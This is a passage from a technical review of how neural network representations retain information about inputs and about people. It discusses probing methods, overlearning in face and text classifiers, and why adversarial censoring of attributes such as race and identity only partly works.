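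Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let S be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pair (a, b) determines S, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the two cases, and a linear probe can do no better than give each a probability of one half. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer computes S and stores it as a number, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the layer adds no information about the input.

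Processing can add usable information about a person, but it cannot add mutual information. A linear probe on the raw pixels of a photograph might predict race poorly because the relevant patterns are spread over many pixels and shift with pose. A network trained for another task may compute features that make race easy for such a probe to predict. This partly explains overlearning, since features that help with the task can also expose other facts.

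Whether a representation retains a fact also depends on the decoder used to recover it. In the earlier example, b is stored as a difference between 0 and 0.001. A linear probe can recover it by multiplying by 1,000, but a decoder that gets the numbers rounded to two decimal places cannot. Asking whether a representation retains race therefore requires specifying the decoder, the precision of the numbers and how many labelled examples the decoder can learn from. A weaker version of the compression argument survives, in which training makes irrelevant facts harder for some class of decoders to recover. Unlike the original, this version can be tested on ordinary networks.

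### Whether narrow training erases the domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) revives the strong version. It argues that training on a single kind of image, or domain, such as X-rays, inevitably erases whatever marks an image as belonging to that domain. If so, a classifier for tissue samples may fail to detect that it has been given a photograph of a house number instead.

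Yang and colleagues split the input into two independent parts, features that distinguish the classes and features that mark the domain. Every training image comes from the same domain, so the domain features never help to predict the label. They prove that a sufficient representation which minimises I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y) holds no information about the domain features. Like the earlier result that b is discarded, this assumes that the network minimises the bottleneck objective. Yang and colleagues treat ordinary supervised training as a variation on that objective, but grant that full compression may not happen in practice. Since cross-entropy has no term for I(X;Z), the theorem alone doesn't establish what an ordinary network discards.

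The experiments are more informative. Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets, including butterflies, playing cards, yoga poses and kidney tissue, to test how well various detectors could tell foreign images from familiar ones. They report each detector's false-positive rate when it is tuned to a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. A perfect detector would score 0, and random guessing would score 95.

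The cleanest comparison uses the same general-purpose image encoder, DINOv2, before and after narrow training. The detector measures how far a new image's representation lies from its nearest neighbours among the training images. With the original encoder, its false-positive rate averaged 0.9 per cent across ten of the datasets, excluding a collection of rock photographs that contained odd outliers. After training on the narrow task, the rate was 25.4 per cent, so narrow training had made an image's domain much harder to identify with this detector.

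Narrow training had not erased the information about the domain, though. Another detector, which applies a different distance measure to the internal representation, scored 18.5 per cent on the same networks. A detector that used only the network's confidence in its answer did worse, at 43.0 per cent. A good deal of information about the domain therefore remained in the representation but was missing from the confidence score. Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure the information itself. They infer a lower bound on it from how well the detectors do, so a poor detector gives a low bound even if the representation holds plenty of information that the detector failed to use.

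Findings about domains also give only weak support for claims about people. The domain is the same for every training image, but race, age and illness vary among the people in a training set and are often correlated with the label. When they are, keeping information about them helps the network predict the label.

### From hidden states to output scores

If a network keeps far more information than its answer requires, it must lose the excess at some point before it answers. The Apple study *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for that point in three models that answer questions about images. The researchers showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply, yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information.

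Before it produces a word, such a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the likelier the token. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states, on the two scores for "yes" and "no", and on larger sets of high-scoring tokens. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, as balanced accuracy in per cent:

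| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best hidden state | 2 scores | About 75 scores | About 500 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 12 | 85 | 14 | 85 | 85 |
| Size of the object in question | 50 | 89 | 56 | 81 | 87 |
| Whether a person is in the picture, when the question was about something else | 50 | 94 | 50 | 73 | 92 |

The colour and size results come from computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the last row comes from everyday photographs. The question sometimes included the colour ("blue cylinder"), so it is less surprising that the probe could recover it. But probes also recovered properties of the object that were not in the question, though somewhat less accurately.

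The last row is the most relevant to privacy. The hidden state reveals whether there is a person in the photograph, but the scores for "yes" and "no" do not. The model therefore discards that fact only at the final step, and only for someone who sees just those two scores. With a few hundred scores, the fact is almost as easy to read as in the hidden state. Many commercial services reveal the 20 highest scores for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that restriction, accuracy fell to 58 per cent for the presence of a person and to 48 per cent for colour, the latter still four times the rate for guessing. In two tasks on the computer-generated scenes, about 5,000 queries were enough to train a probe close to its best performance.

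Developers train such models to answer all sorts of questions, and the user's next one might well be about the person, so the information is unnecessary only for the question asked. The experiment shows that the model's internal state still holds more than a narrow question requires.

### What depth, width, skip connections and training do

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained layers with random ones in nine well-known image classifiers. A convolutional layer processes its input one small patch at a time. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the layer's outputs, using 40,000 patches to fit the decoder and 8,000 others to test it. Their score, recoverability, is the fraction of the variation in the patches that the decoder reconstructs. They then gave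 the layer random weights and repeated the procedure. They describe the score as closer to V-information than to mutual information because the decoders are limited.

Deeper layers tend to preserve less of their input. In seven of the nine networks, the decoder could recover nearly everything from the first layer that reads patches wider than a single point, but only 10 to 40 per cent of the variation from the last such layer. Each score is relative to the layer's own input, so 0.2 in the last layer means that a fifth of the variation reaching that layer can be recovered from its output, not that a fifth of the photograph is left. Losses accumulate across layers because a later layer can't restore what an earlier one has destroyed.

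Width predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. The relevant measure is the number of directions in which the patches entering a layer actually vary, relative to the layer's number of outputs. Where there were at least as many outputs as directions, recovery was nearly perfect at any depth. ResNet50, one of the nine networks, has four layers of identical size at similar depth. The patches entering one of them varied in 3.5 times as many directions as it had outputs, and its recoverability was 0.85. For another, the ratio was 7.6 and recoverability was 0.38. A layer with too few outputs must lose some information whatever its weights are. But this loss does little to protect any particular fact about a person, because a fact like sex or race takes up only a bit or two, and even a layer with 64 outputs has ample room for it.

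Skip connections help preserve information. A skip connection adds a layer's input h to the layer's output f(h), giving h + f(h). Two different inputs then give the same result only if f exactly cancels the difference between them. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that skip connections inhibit compression. Language models use these connections throughout, and ResNets have them too. Spiridonov and colleagues tested each convolutional layer separately, so their scores for ResNets leave out any information that bypasses the layer through the skip connection.

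Training made surprisingly little difference, and the networks' layers would lose most of the same information with random weights. Across 13 networks, including four further ones trained on smaller pictures, a trained network's recoverability, averaged over its layers, differed from that of its random version by between −0.103 and +0.039. Training lowered recoverability in ten of the 13, which is consistent with the compression argument, but in four of the networks the difference was smaller than 0.01, and Spiridonov and colleagues regard effects of that size as within the decoder's margin of error.

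The small net effect combines larger effects in opposite directions. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights onto random layers. Copying the directions to which the trained filters respond raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying either how often each neuron is active or how unevenly the filters amplify different directions lowered it in all the networks. In ResNet50, the three effects were +0.035, −0.022 and −0.021, and the overall difference was −0.003. Training seems to preserve information by aligning the filters with the ways images vary, and to lose it by making the neurons more selective.

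The choice of task had a larger effect, and recoverability was unexpectedly higher after the coarser task. In the last layer of one network, VGG16, it was 0.98 after the network learned to sort pictures into ten classes and 0.75 after it learned to sort them into a hundred. The gap was the same size when the layers had random weights, so it comes from the input to those layers. A plausible explanation is that the earlier layers of the ten-class network had already made representations of pictures in the same class more alike, as Goldfeld and colleagues describe, which left less variation to recover. If so, a high score late in a network can be a sign that much of the detail has already been lost.

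Recoverability also gives most weight to large differences between patches, while an attribute may depend on variation that hardly affects the score. A chest tube in an X-ray could be readable after a layer that scores 0.2 but not after one that scores 0.9. In a simulation with tiny black-and-white patches, where the true information could be computed, comparing a task-trained encoder with a random one by the linear score gave the correct answer about which retained more only 68 per cent of the time.

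## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Recoverability covers everything in the input. A probe for a single attribute is closer to what we want to know about people, but its accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a probe predicts depression from a speech recogniser's representations and correctly classifies 90 per cent of recordings, half of them made by people with depression. The probe may have memorised which voices belong to depressed speakers. It might have been just as accurate using representations from an untrained network. Or the speakers may have talked about their depression, so that a transcript would have been enough to detect it.

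Researchers can check each of these explanations, mostly with methods developed in studies of grammar, where the attribute is a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The same reasoning applies to attributes of people.

### Memorising people

Suppose a researcher has ten recordings from each of 100 speakers and splits the 1,000 recordings at random into a training set and a test set for a depression probe. Nearly every speaker will appear in both sets. The probe can then label test recordings correctly by matching voices to their training labels, without detecting any sign of depression.

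*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can memorise. Hewitt and Liang first trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

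| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network does slightly better than the linear probe on the real tags. But it memorises so well that its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

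The equivalent for people is to give each speaker a random label. If a probe can predict that label for new recordings of the same speakers, it can also score well at predicting depression by recognising voices. The usual remedy is a person-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The probe is then tested only on people it wasn't trained on, so it can't predict their random labels better than chance.

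A person-disjoint split isn't always the right choice. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, probed speech models for the speaker's identity and kept every speaker in both the training and test sets, since a probe can't identify a speaker who is missing from its training data. The same split suits an adversary who already has labelled recordings of the person, but it would exaggerate what an adversary could learn about the health of someone whose labelled recordings they don't have.

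A probe can also score well by picking up differences between groups. If one hospital treats most of the depressed patients, a probe might predict depression from traces of that hospital's recording equipment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves anything that position alone predicts. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. For patients, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each hospital.

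*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe got 74 per cent of random tags right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags reflects the probe alone.

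This doubt seems justified, because how easily a probe can memorise labels depends on the representation. The linear probe learned 71 per cent of random tags from ELMo's first layer but only 65 per cent from its second, where individual words are harder to recognise. A high score on random labels also matters for privacy. If a probe can learn an arbitrary label for each person and retrieve it from a new recording, the representation can be used to identify people.

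### How hard the attribute is to learn

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how complex the probe had to be, or how much training data it needed, to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to send labels. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice uses the probe to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The paper gives two methods for calculating the number of bits.

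1. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without compressing them.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length. It is short if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

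For example, suppose an attribute divides 1,000 people into two equal groups. With one representation, the probe guesses at random until it has seen 100 labels, and is then right 90 per cent of the time, with matching confidence. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 1 bit each and encoding the other 900 takes 0.47 bits each, about 522 bits in total. With another representation, the probe reaches the same accuracy but needs 500 labels to do so, and the total is about 734 bits.

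Description length separated the real tags from the random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe got 97.5 per cent of the real tags and 91.9 per cent of the random ones right. Their second method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe itself, gave description lengths of 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but their description length was still greater (267 kilobits against 163). The two methods agreed closely, and their results barely changed across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy was sometimes higher on the real tags and sometimes on the random ones.

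Description length matters for privacy because an adversary needs effort to collect labelled examples. An attribute that can be extracted with labels for 100 people is more exposed than one that requires labels for 100,000, even if the final accuracy is the same.

### What an untrained network reveals

Probing a network with random weights tests whether training is responsible for what a probe finds. Random layers can preserve much of their input, as Spiridonov and colleagues found for image classifiers, so probes on untrained networks often do well. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy from a network with random upper layers and 96.6 per cent from ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training those layers seems to have made almost no difference.

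Selectivity, however, was 20.6 points for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the random network could rely more on recognising individual words. Voita and Titov found a similar contrast on a larger collection of text. Accuracy was 95.7 per cent with random layers and 97.8 per cent with trained ones, but description length was 273 kilobits with random layers and 209 with trained ones.

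In both studies, the lowest layer, which represents each word by itself, kept its trained weights. The comparison therefore shows only what training added in the upper layers, which is less than its total effect. Anyone using an untrained face network as a baseline would also have to decide which layers to randomise, especially if some were first trained on general photographs.

If a probe predicts race as accurately from an untrained network's representations as from a trained network's, training on the task did not cause the leak, but that does not make the leak any smaller.

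### What the input already reveals

Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper objection to probing. They start from the data-processing inequality, which implies that a representation cannot hold more information about an attribute than its input does. If a network gives every sentence a different representation, no information is lost, so each sentence and its representation hold exactly the same amount of information about grammar.

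A perfect probe would give the same result for any network that keeps sentences distinct, so we could learn only about language from it. Similarly, a perfect probe on a face network that keeps photographs distinct would measure how much photographs reveal about race.

The same reasoning led Pimentel and colleagues to reject the common preference for simple probes. A probe's performance gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, so the best available probe gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

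Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, a simpler system that represents each word the same way in every sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by no more than 12 per cent. Some of the estimates for parts of speech were lower for BERT than for fastText. The actual information can't be lower, because BERT's representation of a word in principle determines which word it is. The probes had too little data to use all the information in BERT's representations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted.

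Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude instead that probing should measure usable information, meaning information that a limited decoder can extract. An encrypted document, for example, holds as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. For them, the interesting question is how much usable information a representation adds to a simple baseline.

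Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on simple input features from that of a probe on the representation can understate what the representation adds. Suppose half of 100 people have some attribute. The simple features reveal whether a person has it for 80 of the 100, and the representation reveals it only for the other 20. If each probe guesses at random for the rest, the probe on the features is correct for 90 people on average and the probe on the representation for 60. Subtraction gives −30 points, but a probe with access to both would be correct for all 100, so the representation adds 10 points to what the features provide alone.

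Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the representation, and another on the baseline and the representation together, then take the difference in performance.

One study used conditional probing to revisit the finding that ELMo's second layer holds less information about parts of speech than its first. Subtracting the word-only layer's score as a baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was therefore information that the word alone provides.

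### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg combines an input baseline with an upper limit. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, the ceiling is the most that the full input can predict, and the headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe predicts an attribute with an accuracy of 0.94, and the majority baseline is 0.50. The probe closes 88 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. But if a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences in the input reaches 0.92, the probe closes only 25 per cent of the gap between that classifier and a perfect score, (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92).

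Those figures come from Garg's re-reading of the gender probe in the chatbot study by Chen and colleagues, and they also show how much U can change with a small change in the floor. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 at the lower end and zero at the upper end. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores when the headroom is this small.

Headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling, can vanish in two ways. Suppose a probe tests whether a speech network detects depression from the sound of a voice, with the transcript as the floor. If every depressed speaker mentions the diagnosis, the transcript alone shows who is depressed, and the floor rises to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity, because the answer no longer depends on the hidden factor the network would have to infer. If the recordings are too noisy for the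 voice to reveal anything, the ceiling falls to the floor, which Garg calls weak identification. A probe can't show in either case whether the network can detect depression from a voice.

Garg tested the method on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for the total weight and measured success by R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction explains (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). When Garg switched to noisier studies, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the switch and 82 per cent after it, so the fall in R² was not evidence that the representation had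 deteriorated. Conditional probing has no ceiling, and its measured gain with linear probes roughly halved after the switch, from 0.58 to 0.31.

Garg then applied the method to well-known claims about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents where places are, based on linear probes that could predict their coordinates from its hidden states. Garg's floor for this claim uses only the spelling of each place name, since letter sequences can be clues to a country or a borough. Li and colleagues had reported that Othello-GPT, a network that receives only the moves of a board game, represents the state of the board. In Othello, placing a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Garg's floor for this game includes which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips.

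| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| The same, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

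The scores for places are R² for the largest Llama-2 model, and those for Othello are accuracies, with a majority baseline of 0.46.

Worldwide, the model's hidden states provide much more information than the spelling of place names alone. Within New York City they add almost nothing measurable, so the probe's success there may come from borough names and street numbers.

The accuracy of a linear probe in the Othello results depends on how the board is labeled. When discs are labeled black or white, the probe does worse than assuming that each disc keeps the color of the player who placed it. Its accuracy of 0.74 is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips, even though it is well above 0.46. If the labels are instead relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe gets nearly every square right, which requires tracking flips.

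U depends on the choice of floor. If the floor for the Othello squares includes only the square's position and the number of moves so far, the nonlinear probe recovers 72 per cent of the headroom for black and white instead of 45. Garg therefore recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several floors when none is the obvious choice.

The ceiling is also uncertain, except for Othello, where it is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Nobody can estimate it for the places, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make a positive U too low. A better classifier of spellings would raise the floor and reduce U. These values are approximate because the two errors affect U in opposite directions.

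### Privacy and interpretability

Which baseline to use depends on the question.

| If the probe beats | Then |
|---|---|
| The majority baseline | The representation reveals something about the attribute |
| The best guess from the task label | It reveals more than the task's answer does |
| The same probe on random labels for each person | The probe does more than recognise people |
| The same probe on an untrained network | Training made the attribute easier to read |
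| A classifier using simple features of the input | The network adds something that this classifier missed |

To assess privacy, a probe's accuracy should be compared with what an observer could infer without the representation, usually from the majority baseline or the task label. Interpretability researchers want to know what the network has computed, so the untrained network and the input baselines matter more to them. Even a probe that beats every baseline in the table does not show whether the network uses the attribute, which requires a different kind of experiment.

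The probe with an accuracy of 0.94 and a floor of 0.92 is poor evidence that the chatbot worked out anything about gender beyond the obvious cues in the wording, but it does show that the representation can reveal gender. If a phone keeps the conversation private and sends a company only the representation, the company could guess the user's gender correctly 94 per cent of the time instead of 50. The low U would make this leak less serious only if the company already had the conversation, because the company would then learn little more from the representation.

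An observer with few labelled examples can learn more from a representation than from its input. Garg's spelling classifier learns geography only from the places in the probe's training data, while Llama-2's hidden states also contain knowledge from the model's own training. An observer without that knowledge may find it much easier to infer a place's location, or a person's illness, from the hidden states than from the text.

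Privacy tests and interpretability research also call for different probes. An adversary will use whatever works, so a privacy test needs the strongest probe available, which Pimentel and colleagues also recommend, for different reasons. A linear probe's failure is little reassurance. In interpretability research, a simple probe is useful because its success suggests that the information is in a form later layers could easily use.

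Higher probe accuracy doesn't mean that an attribute plays a larger part in the representation, because an attribute can be easy to decode and still account for little of it. Shen and colleagues identified speakers from a speech model's hidden states with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy, and individual speech sounds with 70.3 per cent. They consider such probes indispensable for finding out whether a model exposes a speaker's identity, but the two scores can't show whether identity or speech sounds shape the representation more. To find out, they predict the representation from known features, including the speaker and the speech sounds, then remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

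## Classifiers of faces and text that also reveal identity and race

In the study that introduced the term overlearning, Song and Shmatikov compared their probes only with the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common class. Their results show that ordinary classifiers reveal personal facts, but are weaker evidence about why the classifiers do so.

They trained seven networks, each for one task, on medical records, photographs, tweets and reviews. For each network, they picked an attribute other than the task label and tried to infer it from the last layer before the output. The attack used a small neural network trained on half as many labelled examples as the original network. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "guessing" is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

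| Data | Task | Task accuracy | Attribute | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | 84.3 | Age, in nine bands | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | 90.4 | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | 98.8 | Identity, 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Scenes | Indoors or outdoors | 91.4 | Type of scene, 365 types | 1.4 | 31.0 |
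| Tweets | Author's age | 76.2 | Author, 151 people | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Yelp reviews | Score from 1 to 5 | 57.8 | Author, 137 people | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Photo albums | Who the person is | 77.3 | Whether two heads come from the same photo | 68.5 | 88.0 |

The attack is more accurate than guessing in every row. The first FaceScrub network chose between only two answers, but the adversary could use its last layer to pick the right person out of 500 a third of the time.

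### Are the attributes really unrelated to the tasks?

Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as statistically uncorrelated with the task labels. As evidence, they report values between 0.03 and 0.15 for Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1. The association is indeed weak for gender and race.

The reported value of 0.044 for gender and identity can't be right. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, so identity fully determines the task label, and the standard formula gives 1. The reported value is close to 1/√500, roughly what the formula gives if one divides by the number of people instead of the number of genders. The value for scenes, 0.052, is 1/√365, so it probably has the same error.

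Fundamental leakage explains little of the identity result. Someone who knows only a person's gender can do no better than name the most photographed person of that gender. Nobody accounts for more than 1.42 per cent of the photographs, so this guess is right at most 2.84 per cent of the time across the two genders, far below 33.7 per cent. Fundamental leakage could be much larger for tweets, because some age groups may contain only a few authors. The study doesn't report how often the author could be guessed from age alone.

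In the two identity experiments, the adversary needs labelled examples of everyone they hope to name, so the same people probably appear in the training and test data. If they do, a network can predict the age of a tweet's author, or the gender of a person in a photo, by recognising the individual. Identity would then help with the task in these experiments, even if it would not help classify strangers. The race result avoids this problem because race is a poor predictor of gender.

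That result has a different weakness, because Song and Shmatikov did not run the attack on the raw photographs or on an untrained network for comparison. An untrained network's random layers preserve much of their input, and skin colour is visible across much of a photograph of a face. The accuracy of 62.2 per cent could therefore mean that training for gender made race easier to infer, made no difference, or discarded most of what an untrained network would have revealed.

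### Re-using a network for another purpose

A second experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of training. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of each trained network, attached new layers, and trained the resulting network to predict the sensitive attribute from a small dataset, 2 to 10 per cent the size of the original. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

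Re-purposing raised accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points for identifying faces, by 7 to 13 for identifying who wrote a tweet and by 0.3 to 4.7 for race. For health records, the differences in Song and Shmatikov's table range from −1.2 to +0.4 points and three of the five are negative, which contradicts their statement that the re-purposed networks always did better.

Since the two networks differed only in their starting weights, training for gender must have produced features that help tell people apart. But those weights could still change when the network was re-purposed, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the original representation held. The experiment is more relevant to regulation. European data protection law requires companies to disclose what they collect data for, but Song and Shmatikov point out that someone can re-purpose a trained network even after its owner has deleted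 the training data.

### Networks trained on faces of one race

In their most surprising experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of only one race, then attacked the classifiers' representations of faces of four races. The adversary identified race correctly 61.95 per cent of the time when the classifier was trained on White faces, 61.99 per cent for Black, 60.85 per cent for Asian and 60.81 per cent for Indian, compared with 62.18 per cent when it was trained on all races.

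The paper describes this as recognising races absent from the training data, which is misleading. The adversary's own classifier recognises race, not the gender classifier, and it was trained on labelled examples of all the races.

This result need not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which implies that a network erases any feature that is constant in its training data, because ordinary training may not meet the theorem's conditions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, makes the weaker claim that training on a single domain tends to push such features into directions along which the representation varies little. A probe can amplify a faint signal, so race could be attenuated and still easy to recover.

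Race was probably also not constant in the sense the theorem requires. Skin tone and face shape vary among people of one race, and lighting changes how dark a face looks. A network trained only on White faces therefore still has to process variation in many of the features that an adversary would use to infer race. Some of these features, such as the contrast between lips and skin, may help it predict gender.

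The simplest explanation is that the information passes through the layers regardless of training. The five accuracies lie within 1.4 points of one another, as one would expect if the choice of training faces hardly mattered. An untrained network would have been a natural sixth case for testing this explanation.

### Censoring as a test of need

If a network does its task equally well after someone removes an attribute from its representation, the task did not need that attribute. Censoring can therefore test what a task needs as well as protect users' privacy. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the task needed the attribute, because the removal method may have damaged other information too.

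Most researchers censor by training the network against an opponent. An encoder E produces the representation z, a classifier C predicts the task label y from it, and a discriminator D tries to guess the sensitive attribute s. In the version Song and Shmatikov used, the three play the following game:

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of γ · log p(s|z) − log p(y|z)

Training adjusts the discriminator to give the true attribute a high probability. It adjusts the encoder and classifier to make that probability low and the probability of the correct task label high. γ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets relative to doing the task.

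They also tried an information-based method, which maximises I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X) − λ · I(Z;S). The first two terms are a version of the bottleneck objective, and the third penalises information about the named attribute. Here are the accuracies for five of the networks, in per cent.

| Task and attribute | Task: uncensored | Adversarial | Information-based | Attribute: guessing | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information-based |
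|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender, identity | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors, type of scene | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Age, author of tweet | 76.2 | 58.0 | – | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Person, same photo | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

The table only partly supports Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress what a network has overlearned. The information-based method removed nearly all information about the type of scene while lowering accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes by 1.6 points, so that task hardly seems to require the scene type. For race, adversarial censoring removed almost half of the attack's advantage over guessing and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On tweets, the age classifier lost 18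 points while the attack that identifies authors lost only four, which fits the suspicion that the classifier had been recognising authors.

Some of this protection was illusory. Song and Shmatikov also tried an attack they call de-censoring. They first train another network to predict the sensitive attribute from the inputs, then learn a transformation that turns censored representations into approximations of that network's features, and guess the attribute from the result. After adversarial censoring, this raised the attack's accuracy from 53.3 to 59.4 per cent for race and from 30.2 to 40.4 per cent for identity. The accuracy for identity was then higher than the 33.7 per cent they got without any censoring. A transformation can't add information about the photograph, so the simpler attack must have missed some of it. De-censoring was less effective against the information-based method,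 where it raised accuracy by one percentage point for race, from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent for the type of scene, and from 10.6 to 16.4 per cent for identity.

Strengthening the censoring by increasing γ did not help much either, and in the race and Yelp experiments it made the attack more successful.

### An opponent at chance proves little

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already found the central weakness of adversarial censoring in text, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They deleted the emojis from tweets and trained networks to predict whether those emojis had been positive or negative. The demographic attribute was race, which an earlier project had estimated from the author's location and wording, so in practice the labels separated tweets in African-American English from tweets in Standard American English.

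Their design avoids several of the problems with the overlearning study. They balanced the data so that each race had the same share of positive and negative tweets, so knowing the task label doesn't help predict race, and guessing is right half the time. They also trained a network directly on race, which was 83.9 per cent accurate. A new classifier recovered race from the emotion network's representation with 64.5 per cent accuracy, 43 per cent of the way from guessing to the directly trained network. It was 71.5 per cent accurate on the representation of a network trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

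Elazar and Goldberg then trained the encoder to remove information about race, but some remained. The removal seemed to have worked perfectly during training, when the opponent's accuracy dropped to 49 per cent. However, when they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, it reached 56 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on new tweets.

This can happen because the encoder is trained only against its current opponent. It can shift the information into a form that opponent does not detect, and it keeps changing while the opponent learns to find the information again. A fresh attacker is trained after the encoder has stopped changing. Using five opponents at once lowered the fresh attacker's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain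 rarer words, perhaps because those words appeared too rarely in training for the censoring to adjust how the network represented them.

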